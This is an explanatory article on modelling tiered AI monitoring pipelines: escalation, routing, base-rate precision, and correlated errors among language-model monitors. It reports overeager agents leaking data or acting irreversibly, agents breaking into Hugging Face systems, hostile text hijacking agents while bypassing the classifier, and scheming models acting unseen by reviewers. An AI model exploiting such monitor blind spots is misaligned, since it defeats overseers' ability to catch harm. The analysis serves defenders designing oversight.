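# Modelling escalation and routing in tiered AI monitoring pipelines

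## What a tiered monitoring pipeline is and what a model of it must contain

A tiered monitoring pipeline is a sequence of checks on what an AI system writes or does, ordered from cheap to expensive. Every output first goes through an automatic check. Outputs that look suspicious go on to a slower, more careful check, often by another AI system instructed to look for particular kinds of harm, and people examine whatever still looks suspicious after that. Companies run these pipelines on chatbot conversations and on agents, which are AI systems that act on a computer by running commands, editing files or sending data over a network. Computer-security teams were already using this arrangement in the 1990s, when they ran automatic alarms over log files and had an officer look into the alarms.

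A model of a pipeline starts from how many outputs arrive, how many of them are harmful, how often each check errs, and how fast people work. From these quantities, the operator can calculate how much harm the pipeline will catch, how many people it needs, and how long cases will wait. Much of the arithmetic is simple, but the results can be surprising, mostly because harmful outputs are so rare.

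### Why the checks come in stages

A large AI service produces too many outputs for people to review them all. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each output can check 32 in an eight-hour day, so a service with 100,000 outputs a day would need 3,125 reviewers each day. Automatic monitors are cheaper, but the most capable ones are still very expensive to run on all traffic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers therefore often apply cheap monitors broadly and keep the stronger ones for riskier activity.

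On any given day, almost all of those 3,125 people would also find nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the safety documentation for one of the company's models, estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate its harassment policy, before other safeguards act. That leaves about 47 violations in 100,000 outputs. A person reading outputs at random would have to read about 2,100 on average to find one violation, which would take about 67 working days at 32 outputs a day. Deliberate sabotage by an agent is presumably rarer than harassment.

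Spreading human attention evenly can catch fewer harmful cases than concentrating it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which targeted escalation raised the share of harmful cases caught by approximately 15 percent over blanket oversight, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It cautions that the gain may not hold at another setting.

### A pipeline in use: Codex Auto-review

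Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a sandbox, a confined environment where it can read files, edit one designated part of the disk and run local commands. Any action outside the sandbox, such as a network call, needs approval. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, hands the approval decision to a separate AI agent.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to the reviewer agent, which approved 713 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials Codex continued by a safer path, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone, so Auto-review reduced interruptions 240-fold. This is in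 line with the "roughly 200x" that the post gives for Auto-review generally, though according to the post the ratios depend on the use case, the environment and the user's sandbox configuration.

These counts show where actions went, but not which actions were harmful. Some of the 7 denials may have stopped harmless commands, and some of the 9,993 actions that ran may have done damage. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a scheming model could act inside the sandbox in ways the reviewer agent never sees. To learn how often Auto-review errs, they used synthetic cases that they knew to be dangerous. The reviewer agent denied 90.3% of the cases in which the agent was overeager (sending data where it should not, weakening security, or doing something irreversible) and 99.3% of those in which hostile text had hijacked the agent. A model of a pipeline has to combine the flows with the error rates.

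### Flags, escalation, routing and review

A stage, or tier, is one check in the sequence. Some stages are monitors, meaning automatic checks, and the last is usually a group of human reviewers. Codex's reviewer agent is automatic, so it counts as a monitor despite its name. Many monitors give each case a score, and the operator picks a threshold; cases that score at or above it go on to a later stage. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) gives the rule for the simplest pipeline, which has one monitor and one person: an action $a$ gets a risk score $s(a)$ between 0 and 100 and runs automatically if $s(a)$ is below the threshold $\theta$; otherwise the person decides.

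A flag is a monitor's verdict that a case is suspicious, and escalation is sending that case to the next, more expensive stage. Turan's rule escalates every case it flags, but a pipeline need not do so. Codex's reviewer agent flagged 7 actions in the snapshot, and only 3 reached a person because Codex found another way to proceed in the other 4, as the system is designed to allow. Charnock and colleagues describe a failure in which a later filter discards cases that an earlier monitor flagged, so nobody reviews the harmful behaviour the pipeline detected. Counting flags as catches would overstate what such a pipeline achieves.

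Routing follows escalation and determines which reviewer or queue receives each case and in what order. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a small pipeline that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had its own automatic check. A small AI model approved the routine actions, about 90 percent of the time, and posted anything sensitive to Slack for a human to review. In this example, escalation is the decision to send an action to a human, while routing determines which colleague picks up the message and whether a request to delete a database is reviewed before a request to fetch a web page. Better routing changes how long dangerous cases wait without changing how many cases are escalated.

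Review can happen before or after an action. Blocking review holds an action until a person or a monitor has decided whether to allow it. In OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, for example, a reviewer agent decides whether an action should run, and execution continues only on approval. After-the-fact review looks at actions that have already gone ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the company using both kinds, with a classifier that checks each command before it runs and an examination of May and June sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged earlier. Blocking review delays every action it holds, while after-the-fact review doesn't delay the agent but may well produce a verdict too late. The verdict helps only if it arrives within the harm window, the time after an action in which intervention can still prevent the harm.

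### Fixing the unit before counting

The modeller must define what counts as one case, because rates depend on the unit: a single action or message, a session (one continuous stretch of work or conversation), or an account. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for the same traffic in two units. About 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with 0.01% of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. Multiplying the user rate by the number of messages would therefore give a monitoring team five to seven times too many expected cases.

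Intervention rates shift in the same way. Vorwerck reports that a team using Claude Code at Gusto, a software company, found a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. The Codex snapshot has 7 denials in 10,000 actions. Despite the apparent gap, the two rates could be equivalent. If each session had 150 actions and denials fell at random, a rate of 7 in 10,000 actions would produce at least one denial in $1 - 0.9993^{150}$, or about 10%, of sessions. The two products may still differ a great deal in how readily they deny actions, but these figures aren't enough to determine whether they do.

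Recall, the share of harmful cases that a check catches, also depends on the unit. Trębacz and colleagues report a recall of 96.1% on one hard benchmark, where a trajectory (the full record of an agent's run) counts as caught if the reviewer agent would reject any of its actions. A trajectory with several harmful actions gives the monitor several chances. A monitor that caught half of all harmful actions, independently, would catch at least one in 97% of trajectories containing five, and the one it caught might be the last. The denominator also needs to be stated, even when the unit is fixed. In the same post, the approval rate is 99.1% of the actions that reached the reviewer agent and 99.93% of all actions.

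The unit should usually be whatever the decision applies to. Blocking applies to an action, while restrictions on a customer apply to an account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which describes the safeguards around its Astra model, mentions more conservative treatment for accounts assessed as higher risk. In some pipelines, monitors score single actions but people read whole sessions. A model of such a pipeline needs to convert flagged actions into cases, since ten flagged actions in one session may make one case for the reviewer.

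### Inputs, outputs and a running example

The example pipeline has two monitors and a team of human reviewers, and each case is one output. The table gives the inputs, whose values are made up, so the results calculated from them are not meant to describe a real system.

| Input | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate, $N$ | cases entering the pipeline per day | 100,000 |
| Prevalence, $\pi$ | share of all cases that are in fact harmful | 0.02% (20 a day) |
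| Recall of each stage, $r_1, r_2, r_H$ | share of the harmful cases reaching the stage that it catches | 95%, 90%, 80% |
| False-positive rate of each monitor, $f_1, f_2$ | share of the harmless cases reaching it that it flags | 5%, 5% |
| Review time, $t$ | a reviewer's time per case | 15 minutes |
| Reviewers | how many people, for how many hours a day | open |
| Harm window | time in which intervention still helps | open |

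A prevalence of 0.02% falls between two of the real figures above, the 0.01% of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania and the 0.047% of outputs that breached a harassment policy. Prevalence depends on how harm is defined. Turan had three AI-simulated reviewers label the same 125 agent actions, and the most pragmatic called 87 safe while the most cautious called 45 safe. The actions were deliberately hard and the reviewers were not people, but prevalence and recall still have no fixed value until an operator has written down what counts as harmful.

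The example also assumes that the first monitor sees every output, but in real pipelines some outputs go unmonitored. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported less than 0.1% of its internal traffic as unmonitored, yet the monitors that read its agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests where the incident began. Recall depends on the share of *harmful* cases that the monitors cover, and high coverage of all traffic is weak evidence that this share is high.

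The inputs determine how many cases reach each stage per day. The first monitor flags 19 of the 20 harmful outputs (95%) and 4,999 of the 99,980 harmless ones (5%). The second monitor checks only these 5,018 and passes on 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. People then recognise 80% of the harmful cases they review. Fractional counts in the table are daily averages.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Share harmful |
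|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the pipeline | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 | 0.02% |
| Flagged by stage 1 | 19 | 4,999 | 5,018 | 0.38% |
| Passed on by stage 2 to people | 17.1 | 250 | 267 | 6.4% |
| Recognised as harmful by people | 13.7 | | | |

The recall of the whole pipeline is $r_1 r_2 r_H = 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.80 = 68.4\%$. Although each stage has a recall of at least 80%, together they miss 6.3 harmful outputs a day: 1 at the first monitor, 1.9 at the second and 3.4 at human review. The rates can be multiplied because each is measured on the cases that its stage receives. Multiplying rates measured separately on all traffic could give the wrong recall, since stages may err on the same cases. The example also assumes that reviewers never judge a harmless case to be harmful. Such mistakes would do users some harm, but they would not change the recall or the number of cases to review.

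At 15 minutes each, 267 cases take about 67 hours of reviewer time a day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the basic constraint: proper review is possible only while $VL \le C$, where $V$ is the number of outputs that need review, $L$ is the reviewer time for each and $C$ is the reviewer time available. Meeting this constraint here requires at least nine people who each spend a full eight-hour day on review, and cases will still queue at times.

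With the same numbers but no second monitor, all 5,018 flags would go to people, which would take about 1,254 hours of work a day, or 157 full-time reviewers. Recall would be 76% instead of 68.4%, provided that reviewers kept up their 80% catch rate while reading almost nothing but harmless cases. Adding the second monitor therefore means 1.5 fewer catches a day but saves nearly 1,190 hours of daily reading. Most operators would readily accept that trade, though they might not if one of the missed cases could be a catastrophe.

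Recall, precision (the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful) and workload can be calculated from case counts alone. Waiting time also depends on how many reviewers there are and how unevenly cases arrive. Timely recall, the share of harmful cases caught before their harm window closes, depends on both the waiting time and the harm window, and it can never exceed the 68.4%. An operator can compare a model's outputs with measurements from the live system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking, among other things, the age of the approval queue, the escalation rate and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers notice. It also recommends slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the load exceeds capacity.

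### Why precision stays low

In the example, the monitors together send 85.5% of harmful outputs and only 0.25% of harmless ones to a person. About 94 of every 100 cases that reach a person are still harmless, because there are 4,999 harmless outputs for every harmful one.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for alarms on computer networks. For a monitor, or a chain of monitors, with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, Bayes' theorem gives

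$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The formula is easier to use as odds. Before any check, the odds that an output is harmful are 1 to 4,999. A flag from stage 1 multiplies them by $r_1/f_1 = 0.95/0.05 = 19$, and being passed on by stage 2 multiplies them again by $0.90/0.05 = 18$. Together that is a factor of 342, a great deal of evidence, and it moves the odds only to about 1 in 15 (342 to 4,999), which is a precision of 6.4%. Keeping the monitors exactly as they are and changing only how common harm is gives the following:

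| Harmful outputs per 100,000 | Cases reaching people | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 252 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 267 | 6.4% |
| 200 | 421 | 41% |
| 2,000 | 1,955 | 87% |

A vendor who tests a monitor on a sample in which a fiftieth of the cases are harmful will therefore see a precision that no customer with rare harms will ever see. (In practice a surge of harmful outputs may also be of a kind that the monitors handle better or worse than usual, and then $r$ changes too.)

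In Axelsson's own, harsher example, an installation logs a million records a day and has two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are harmful. Even with perfect recall, the false-positive rate would have to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. He concluded that false alarms, not missed intrusions, limit how useful a detection system can be, and noted that even large differences in recall hardly changed his result.

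The same is true in the running example. If both monitors had perfect recall, the precision of the cases that reach people would rise from 6.4% to only 7.4%. Halving the second monitor's false-positive rate from 5% to 2.5% would instead raise precision to 12%. For half of the escalated cases to be harmful, the false-positive rate would have to drop to about 0.34% with no loss of recall, and a monitor that flags fewer cases usually misses more of the harmful ones. OpenAI describes the same tradeoff in its work on distress in conversations, where useful recall requires tolerating some false positives.

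A pipeline with low precision may still be working. In the example, about one in 16 of the cases that reviewers see is harmful, compared with one in 5,000 if they read outputs at random. But low precision means that reviewers spend more than 62 of their 67 hours on harmless outputs. Even on a day with no harmful outputs, they would receive 250 cases.

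## How stages combine and whether their errors are independent

Multiplying the stages' rates, as the example did, requires rates for the cases that reach each stage. Operators often have only figures from a vendor's test set, or from a trial in which each monitor ran alone. Multiplying those figures assumes that the monitors err independently, which monitors built on language models usually don't. Shared errors mostly create more work for people if the pipeline requires every stage to flag a case, and mostly lead to more missed harm if a single flag is enough.

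### Stages in series

Write $H$ for a harmful case and $A_k$ for a flag from stage $k$. In a series, a case moves forward only while every stage flags it, so the recall of $K$ stages is

$$R = P(A_1 \mid H)\; P(A_2 \mid H, A_1) \cdots P(A_K \mid H, A_1, \dots, A_{K-1}).$$

The final false-positive rate $F$ is the same product, calculated for harmless cases instead of harmful ones. Both products follow from the chain rule of probability, so they hold whether or not the stages' errors are independent, provided each factor is a rate among the cases the earlier stages passed on. For the two monitors in the example, $R = 0.95 \times 0.90 = 85.5\%$ and $F = 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$.

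No factor exceeds 1, so adding a stage can never raise recall. Even with a perfect second monitor and perfect reviewers, recall in the example would still be 95%, because later stages cannot recover a case that stage 1 did not flag. A stage is worth adding when it cuts false alarms far more than it cuts catches, as the second monitor does in the example.

The face detector that Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001 was such a cascade. It ran increasingly complex classifiers over each patch of an image and dropped the patch at the first rejection. Ten stages that each keep 99% of faces and 30% of other patches would together keep about 90% of faces and six in a million of the other patches. Multiplying the rates this way requires each stage's rates to be measured on patches that passed the earlier stages, and Viola and Jones trained each later stage on such patches.

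### Monitors in parallel

Monitors can also run side by side, with a flag from either one enough to escalate. The pair then misses a harmful case only if both monitors miss it. Writing $M_k$ for a miss by monitor $k$,

$$R = 1 - P(M_1 \mid H)\; P(M_2 \mid H, M_1).$$

The example's two monitors give very different results in the two arrangements. The figures assume independent errors and the usual 100,000 outputs a day.

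| Arrangement | Recall | False-positive rate | Cases reaching people per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 alone | 95% | 5% | 5,018 |
| Series: both must flag | 85.5% | 0.25% | 267 |
| Parallel: either may flag | 99.5% | 9.75% | 9,768 |

Few operators have enough people to read 9,768 cases a day, so parallel monitors make more sense at the front of a series. If a third monitor with the same rates as monitor 2 (90% and 5%) checked everything that the parallel pair flagged, recall would be 89.6% and people would receive about 505 cases a day. This arrangement would make 0.8 more catches a day than the plain series, and people would have 238 more cases to read.

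### Two stages measured end to end

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives error rates after each stage of a working series. Some actions, such as reading files, run without any check. The rest go to a two-stage classifier. Stage 1 answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, stage 2 reasons about the same material at length and decides. The last column of the table is calculated from Anthropic's figures.

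| Test set | Error after stage 1 | Error after both stages | Effect of stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions: harmless ones blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | keeps 4.7% of false alarms |
| 52 real overeager actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% | drops 11% of true catches |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% | drops 4% of true catches |

The product rule gives stage 2's rates on the actions that stage 1 flags. Stage 2 also flags $0.4/8.5 = 4.7\%$ of the harmless ones. Recall on overeager actions falls from 93.4% to 83%, so stage 2 flags $83/93.4 = 88.9\%$ of the overeager ones it receives. A stage 2 flag therefore multiplies the odds that an action is overeager by about 19, close to the factor of 18 that the example assumes for its second monitor.

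The 52 overeager actions leave a lot of room. Nine misses out of 52 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%, at the usual 95% confidence. The 11% that stage 2 drops amounts to five or six actions. (Stage 1's 6.6% isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic presumably averaged several runs.)

Both stages use the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same prompt except for the final instruction. This saves money because stage 2 can reuse almost all of stage 1's processing. It doesn't invalidate the combined error rate, because Anthropic ran stage 2 on the actions that stage 1 had flagged. Testing the stages separately and multiplying their error rates could have given a figure that was far too low. Suppose that stage 2, run on all traffic, would almost never block an action that stage 1 allows, which is plausible given stage 1's bias toward blocking.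 Tested alone, stage 2 would then block about 0.4% of harmless actions. Multiplying that by stage 1's 8.5% gives 0.034%, about one-twelfth of the true rate for the pair.

A third stage of the same kind would probably add little. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something in the session for the user's consent. "Clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. The same model would probably repeat that mistake if it read the same transcript again.

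### What independence requires, and what happens without it

Conditional independence of two stages consists of two conditions, one for harmful cases and one for harmless cases ($\bar H$):

$$P(A_2 \mid H, A_1) = P(A_2 \mid H), \qquad P(A_2 \mid \bar H, A_1) = P(A_2 \mid \bar H).$$

For the stages' errors to be independent, a stage 1 flag must not change the chance of a stage 2 flag among harmful cases or among harmless ones. The verdicts can still be related across all traffic. In the example, stage 2 would flag 5.02% of all outputs but flags 5.32% of those that stage 1 flagged, because harm is more common among them.

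The conditions for independent errors are hard to meet because "harmful" covers very different cases. Deleting a production database is easy to spot, while a slow leak of customer records may look like routine work. If both monitors struggle with leaks, then when one misses a harmful case, the other is more likely to miss it too.

Now suppose that the example's stage 2 rates of 90% and 5% came from a separate test set and not from the cases that stage 1 flags. The two tests alone then limit the combined recall only to

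$$\max(0,\; r_1 + r_2 - 1) \;\le\; R \;\le\; \min(r_1, r_2),$$

and the false-positive rates obey the same inequality. At the lower end, the monitors never miss the same harmful case, so their misses of 5% and 10% add up to 15%. At the upper end, every miss by the better monitor is also a miss by the worse one.

| After both monitors | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
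| Recall | 85.5% | 85% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 0.25% | 0% | 5% |
| Cases reaching people per day | 267 | 17 | 5,017 |

In a series, dependence between the monitors' errors hardly changes recall, and raises it if they tend to err together. The false-positive rate, however, could be 20 times the product of the two stages' rates, in which case stage 2 would remove no false alarms. Dependence therefore mainly affects how many reviewers are needed. If the joint false-positive rate were 0.5% instead of 0.25%, reviewers would receive about 517 cases a day. At 15 minutes a case, that requires at least six reviewers on duty around the clock instead of three, or 17 people working eight-hour days instead of nine. Precision would fall from 6.4% to 3.3%.

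It takes very little dependence to double the rate. For two events with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$P(\text{both}) = p_1 p_2 + \varphi \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the ordinary correlation between the two yes-or-no variables. With both false-positive rates at 5%, the square root is 0.0475, so a correlation of about 0.05 is enough to raise the joint rate from 0.25% to 0.5%. A correlation of 0.3 would raise it to about 1.7% and send almost 1,700 cases a day to people.

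When monitors run in parallel, correlated errors reduce recall. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful cases jointly miss 1% if their errors are independent. If they share one verdict 30% of the time and otherwise err independently, they jointly miss $0.3 \times 10\% + 0.7 \times 1\% = 3.7\%$. With 20 harmful outputs a day, that is about 270 misses a year instead of 73. At worst, the second monitor catches nothing the first missed, and the pair misses the full 10%.

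The same algebra applies to the human stage, but whether people catch what monitors miss also depends on their workload and on how cases reach them.

### Evidence that language models err together

Much of the evidence comes from question-answering tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public sets of multiple-choice results, one from Hugging Face with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and one from Stanford's Helm project with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face set, compared with 12.7% for random choices. On Helm they did so 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choices.

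Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did models with the same base architecture. Two accurate models also tended to share wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. An operator who upgrades both monitors to the best models available may therefore increase the overlap in their errors.

These percentages can't go straight into a pipeline model. A question with four options offers three ways to be wrong, but a monitor that decides between harmful and harmless has only one, so two wrong monitors always agree. What matters for a pipeline is how often both are wrong about the same case. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that captures this, called error consistency:

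$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from their accuracies alone. Two independent models with 90% accuracy match on 82% of cases, so raw agreement is a poor measure. When two monitors have equal error rates, $k$ equals the correlation $\varphi$ between their errors. Goel and colleagues extended the measure to include the probabilities that models assign to each answer, and found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

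Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade free-text answers without an answer key. All nine tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A monitor that resembles the agent it watches may therefore catch a smaller share of that agent's mistakes than a test with another agent would suggest.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, distinguish two meanings of independence. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 openly available models to 529 estimation questions, and split each error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to that question and a part specific to the single answer. Given the question, the answer-specific parts were practically uncorrelated, but the shared part made up 90.6% of the error variance in the median model.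 Averaging 30 answers from the same model therefore reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

The product rule requires errors to be independent across harmful cases, and independence given the particular case isn't enough. If an operator runs one monitor three times on each case, the runs' random errors may be unrelated, but all three runs may still miss the same leak.

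Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of independent judges. If $N$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, that number is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}.$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language-model judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

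None of these tests involved monitoring, which differs in two ways that limit how well the numbers apply. A monitor's errors depend on the operator's choice of threshold as well as the model's knowledge, so the correlation between the same two models' errors can change with the settings. An attacker may also search for actions that get past every monitor, and exam questions involve no such search. The results make independence a bad default assumption, but they don't establish the correlation for a given pipeline.

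### A direct test on agent actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint errors on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which a monitor should block. The monitors were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language-model judges, three from Anthropic and one recorded as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every monitor judged every action, so Yang could count joint misses directly.

| Pair | Misses alone | Joint misses expected if independent | Joint misses observed |
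|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (both from Anthropic) | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

Misses were significantly correlated for every pair of judges, but not for any pairing of the rules with a judge. The misses of a judge from a third vendor, DeepSeek, still correlated with those of the other four judges at between 0.27 and 0.44. In the worked example above, a correlation of 0.3 almost quadrupled the joint misses, which suggests that correlations of this size are enough to undermine a parallel pair.

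The good result for the rules calls for caution because Yang's planned test of whether the rules and the judges were close enough to independent failed, mostly because joint misses were too rare to settle the question. The rules alone missed 52.9% of one set of actions outside the domain they covered. Every monitor missed most cases in a set of risky shell scripts from another research team, and the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses was about midway between independence and complete overlap. Nobody was trying to evade the monitors in any of these tests. Someone who knows the rules can write a harmful action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it.

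Yang also shows why a monitor's own accuracy is a poor guide to its value in a pipeline. Adding a pack of rules for cloud services reduced the rules' misses by 20%, but the extra rules caught no additional actions that three judges had all missed.

### Modelling shared failures

A model of dependence lets an operator work out joint errors for arrangements that nobody has tested. The simplest comes from Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*. With probability $\rho$ all the monitors are right or wrong together, and otherwise they err independently once it is known whether the case is harmful. For $n$ monitors that each miss a share $p$ of harmful cases, all of them miss

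$$\rho\, p + (1-\rho)\, p^n.$$

This calculation gave the 3.7% above. The first term doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, so with $p = 10\%$ and $\rho = 0.3$, adding parallel monitors can't bring the joint miss rate below 3%.

A Gaussian copula makes the dependence more gradual. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, give each model a hidden score for each case,

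$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\, U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\; \xi_j,$$

where $U$ is common to all the models, $\xi_j$ belongs to model $j$ alone, and all of them are independent standard normal variables. Model $j$ errs when $Z_j$ falls below $\tau_j = \Phi^{-1}(p_j)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $p_j$ is the model's error rate. A low value of $U$ can be read as a case that is hard for everyone. The copula allows monitors to have different error rates, and a full table of pairwise correlations can replace the single $\rho$.

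The two models define $\rho$ differently. In the shared-verdict model, it equals the observed correlation $\varphi$ between errors. In the copula, it is the correlation between hidden scores and is larger. For two monitors that each miss 10% and jointly miss 3.7%, $\varphi$ is 0.3 but the copula's $\rho$ is about 0.57. Using one model's $\rho$ in the other would give a badly wrong joint miss rate.

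Varying difficulty can produce the same 3.7% even if the monitors err independently on cases of equal difficulty. Suppose 90% of harmful cases are easy and each monitor misses 4.5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each monitor misses 59.5%. Each monitor still misses 10% overall, and both miss $0.9 \times 0.045^2 + 0.1 \times 0.595^2 = 3.7\%$ of cases. Yang credits this point to Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that differences in difficulty are enough to make independently written programs fail together. In Yang's own data, difficulty could account for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and what counted as a miss.

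For a pipeline with two monitors, the choice between these models makes no difference once they match the observed pair. It does with a third monitor that also misses 10%:

| Model | Two monitors both miss | Three monitors all miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1% | 0.1% |
| Gaussian copula, $\rho = 0.57$ | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Easy and hard cases | 3.7% | 2.1% |
| Shared verdict, $\rho = 0.3$ | 3.7% | 3.1% |

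### Fitting the models from paired verdicts

To fit either model, the operator runs both monitors on every case in a labelled sample. Logs from monitors run in series are not enough, because stage 2 does not run on the cases that stage 1 let through. Harmful and harmless cases need separate fits, because a single correlation over all traffic would mostly reflect false alarms and provide almost no information about misses.

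For harmful cases, let $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ be the shares that each monitor misses and $\hat p_{12}$ the share that both miss. The correlation is

$$\hat\varphi = \frac{\hat p_{12} - \hat p_1 \hat p_2}{\sqrt{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)\,\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}}.$$

Yang's two judges each missed 59 of 560 actions and both missed 29, which gives $\hat\varphi = 0.43$. In the shared-verdict model, the two judges would thus stand or fall together on 43% of the harmful actions. For the copula, the operator solves

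$$\Phi_2(\hat\tau_1, \hat\tau_2; \rho) = \hat p_{12}$$

for $\rho$ by numerical search, where $\Phi_2$ is the joint distribution function of two standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$. For Yang's judges the answer is about 0.72. The same steps applied to false alarms on harmless cases give the correlation that determines the human workload.

A copula fitted to pairs of models will always reproduce the pairwise results, so it has to be checked against a different statistic. Turkmen and colleagues fitted a copula to 12 models that answered 8,366 yes-or-no medical questions, and compared how many models were wrong at once in the real and simulated data. The two distributions matched closely. As a second check, Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the correlation separately for easy and hard tasks, since it may rise on the hard ones. If it does, an operator who uses one average will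 underestimate joint misses on hard tasks, where they are most likely.

Sample size matters more than the choice of model. In 50 harmful cases, two monitors that each miss 10% would both miss an average of 0.5 cases if their errors were independent and 1.9 if the correlation were 0.3, a difference too small to detect reliably from one sample. Harmless cases are much easier to collect. Among 10,000 of them, the example's monitors would jointly flag about 25 if their errors were independent and about 50 if the joint rate were 0.5%. Operators can therefore estimate how dependence affects staffing much sooner than how it affects recall.

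How verdicts are counted can also change the results. One of Yang's judges often returned "review", meaning that a human should decide. It missed 1.4% of harmful actions if "review" counted as a flag and 9.8% if it didn't, and the choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. In a pipeline where human reviewers read those cases, "review" should count as a flag.

Model updates can also change error rates. The version of Claude Sonnet in Yang's main test missed 95 harmful actions, while an older version in a repeat test missed 21. The judges' misses were about as correlated in both tests. If this pattern holds elsewhere, operators should re-measure error rates after every update but may be able to keep using an old estimate of the correlation for a while.

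### Different models or different inputs

Using models from different developers helps a little with correlated errors. In the medical test, Turkmen and colleagues found copula correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 across families. But five models chosen to complement one another had an error rate of 16.3%, only slightly below the 17.0% for a selection of the most accurate ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams built from a single model, but no mixture beat the team built from the most accurate model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to only 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

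A weak monitor from another family can therefore be a worse choice than a strong one from the same family. When monitors run in parallel, the relevant measure is the joint miss rate, which is the candidate's miss rate multiplied by the overlap between its misses and the existing monitor's. The operator can compare candidates directly on this rate.

Giving monitors different information is a more promising route. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) argues that monitors relying on the same source tend to fail together when that source is false. Claude Code has a version of this approach, in which one check scans files and web pages for hostile instructions before the agent reads them. The two-stage classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the files, the web pages or the agent's own explanations. Hostile text on a web page can therefore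 mislead the agent without reaching the classifier that judges the resulting command.

Withholding information can also hide facts that a monitor needs. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether that name came from a search or whether the agent made it up. Anthropic accepts this in exchange for resistance to hostile text. On its test of overeager actions, the classifier performed worse when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. With commands alone, it missed even fewer overeager actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Each monitor therefore needs enough information to do its own job, because two monitors that each lack a crucial fact may be useless even if their errors are independent.

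### Rules in front of an audit model

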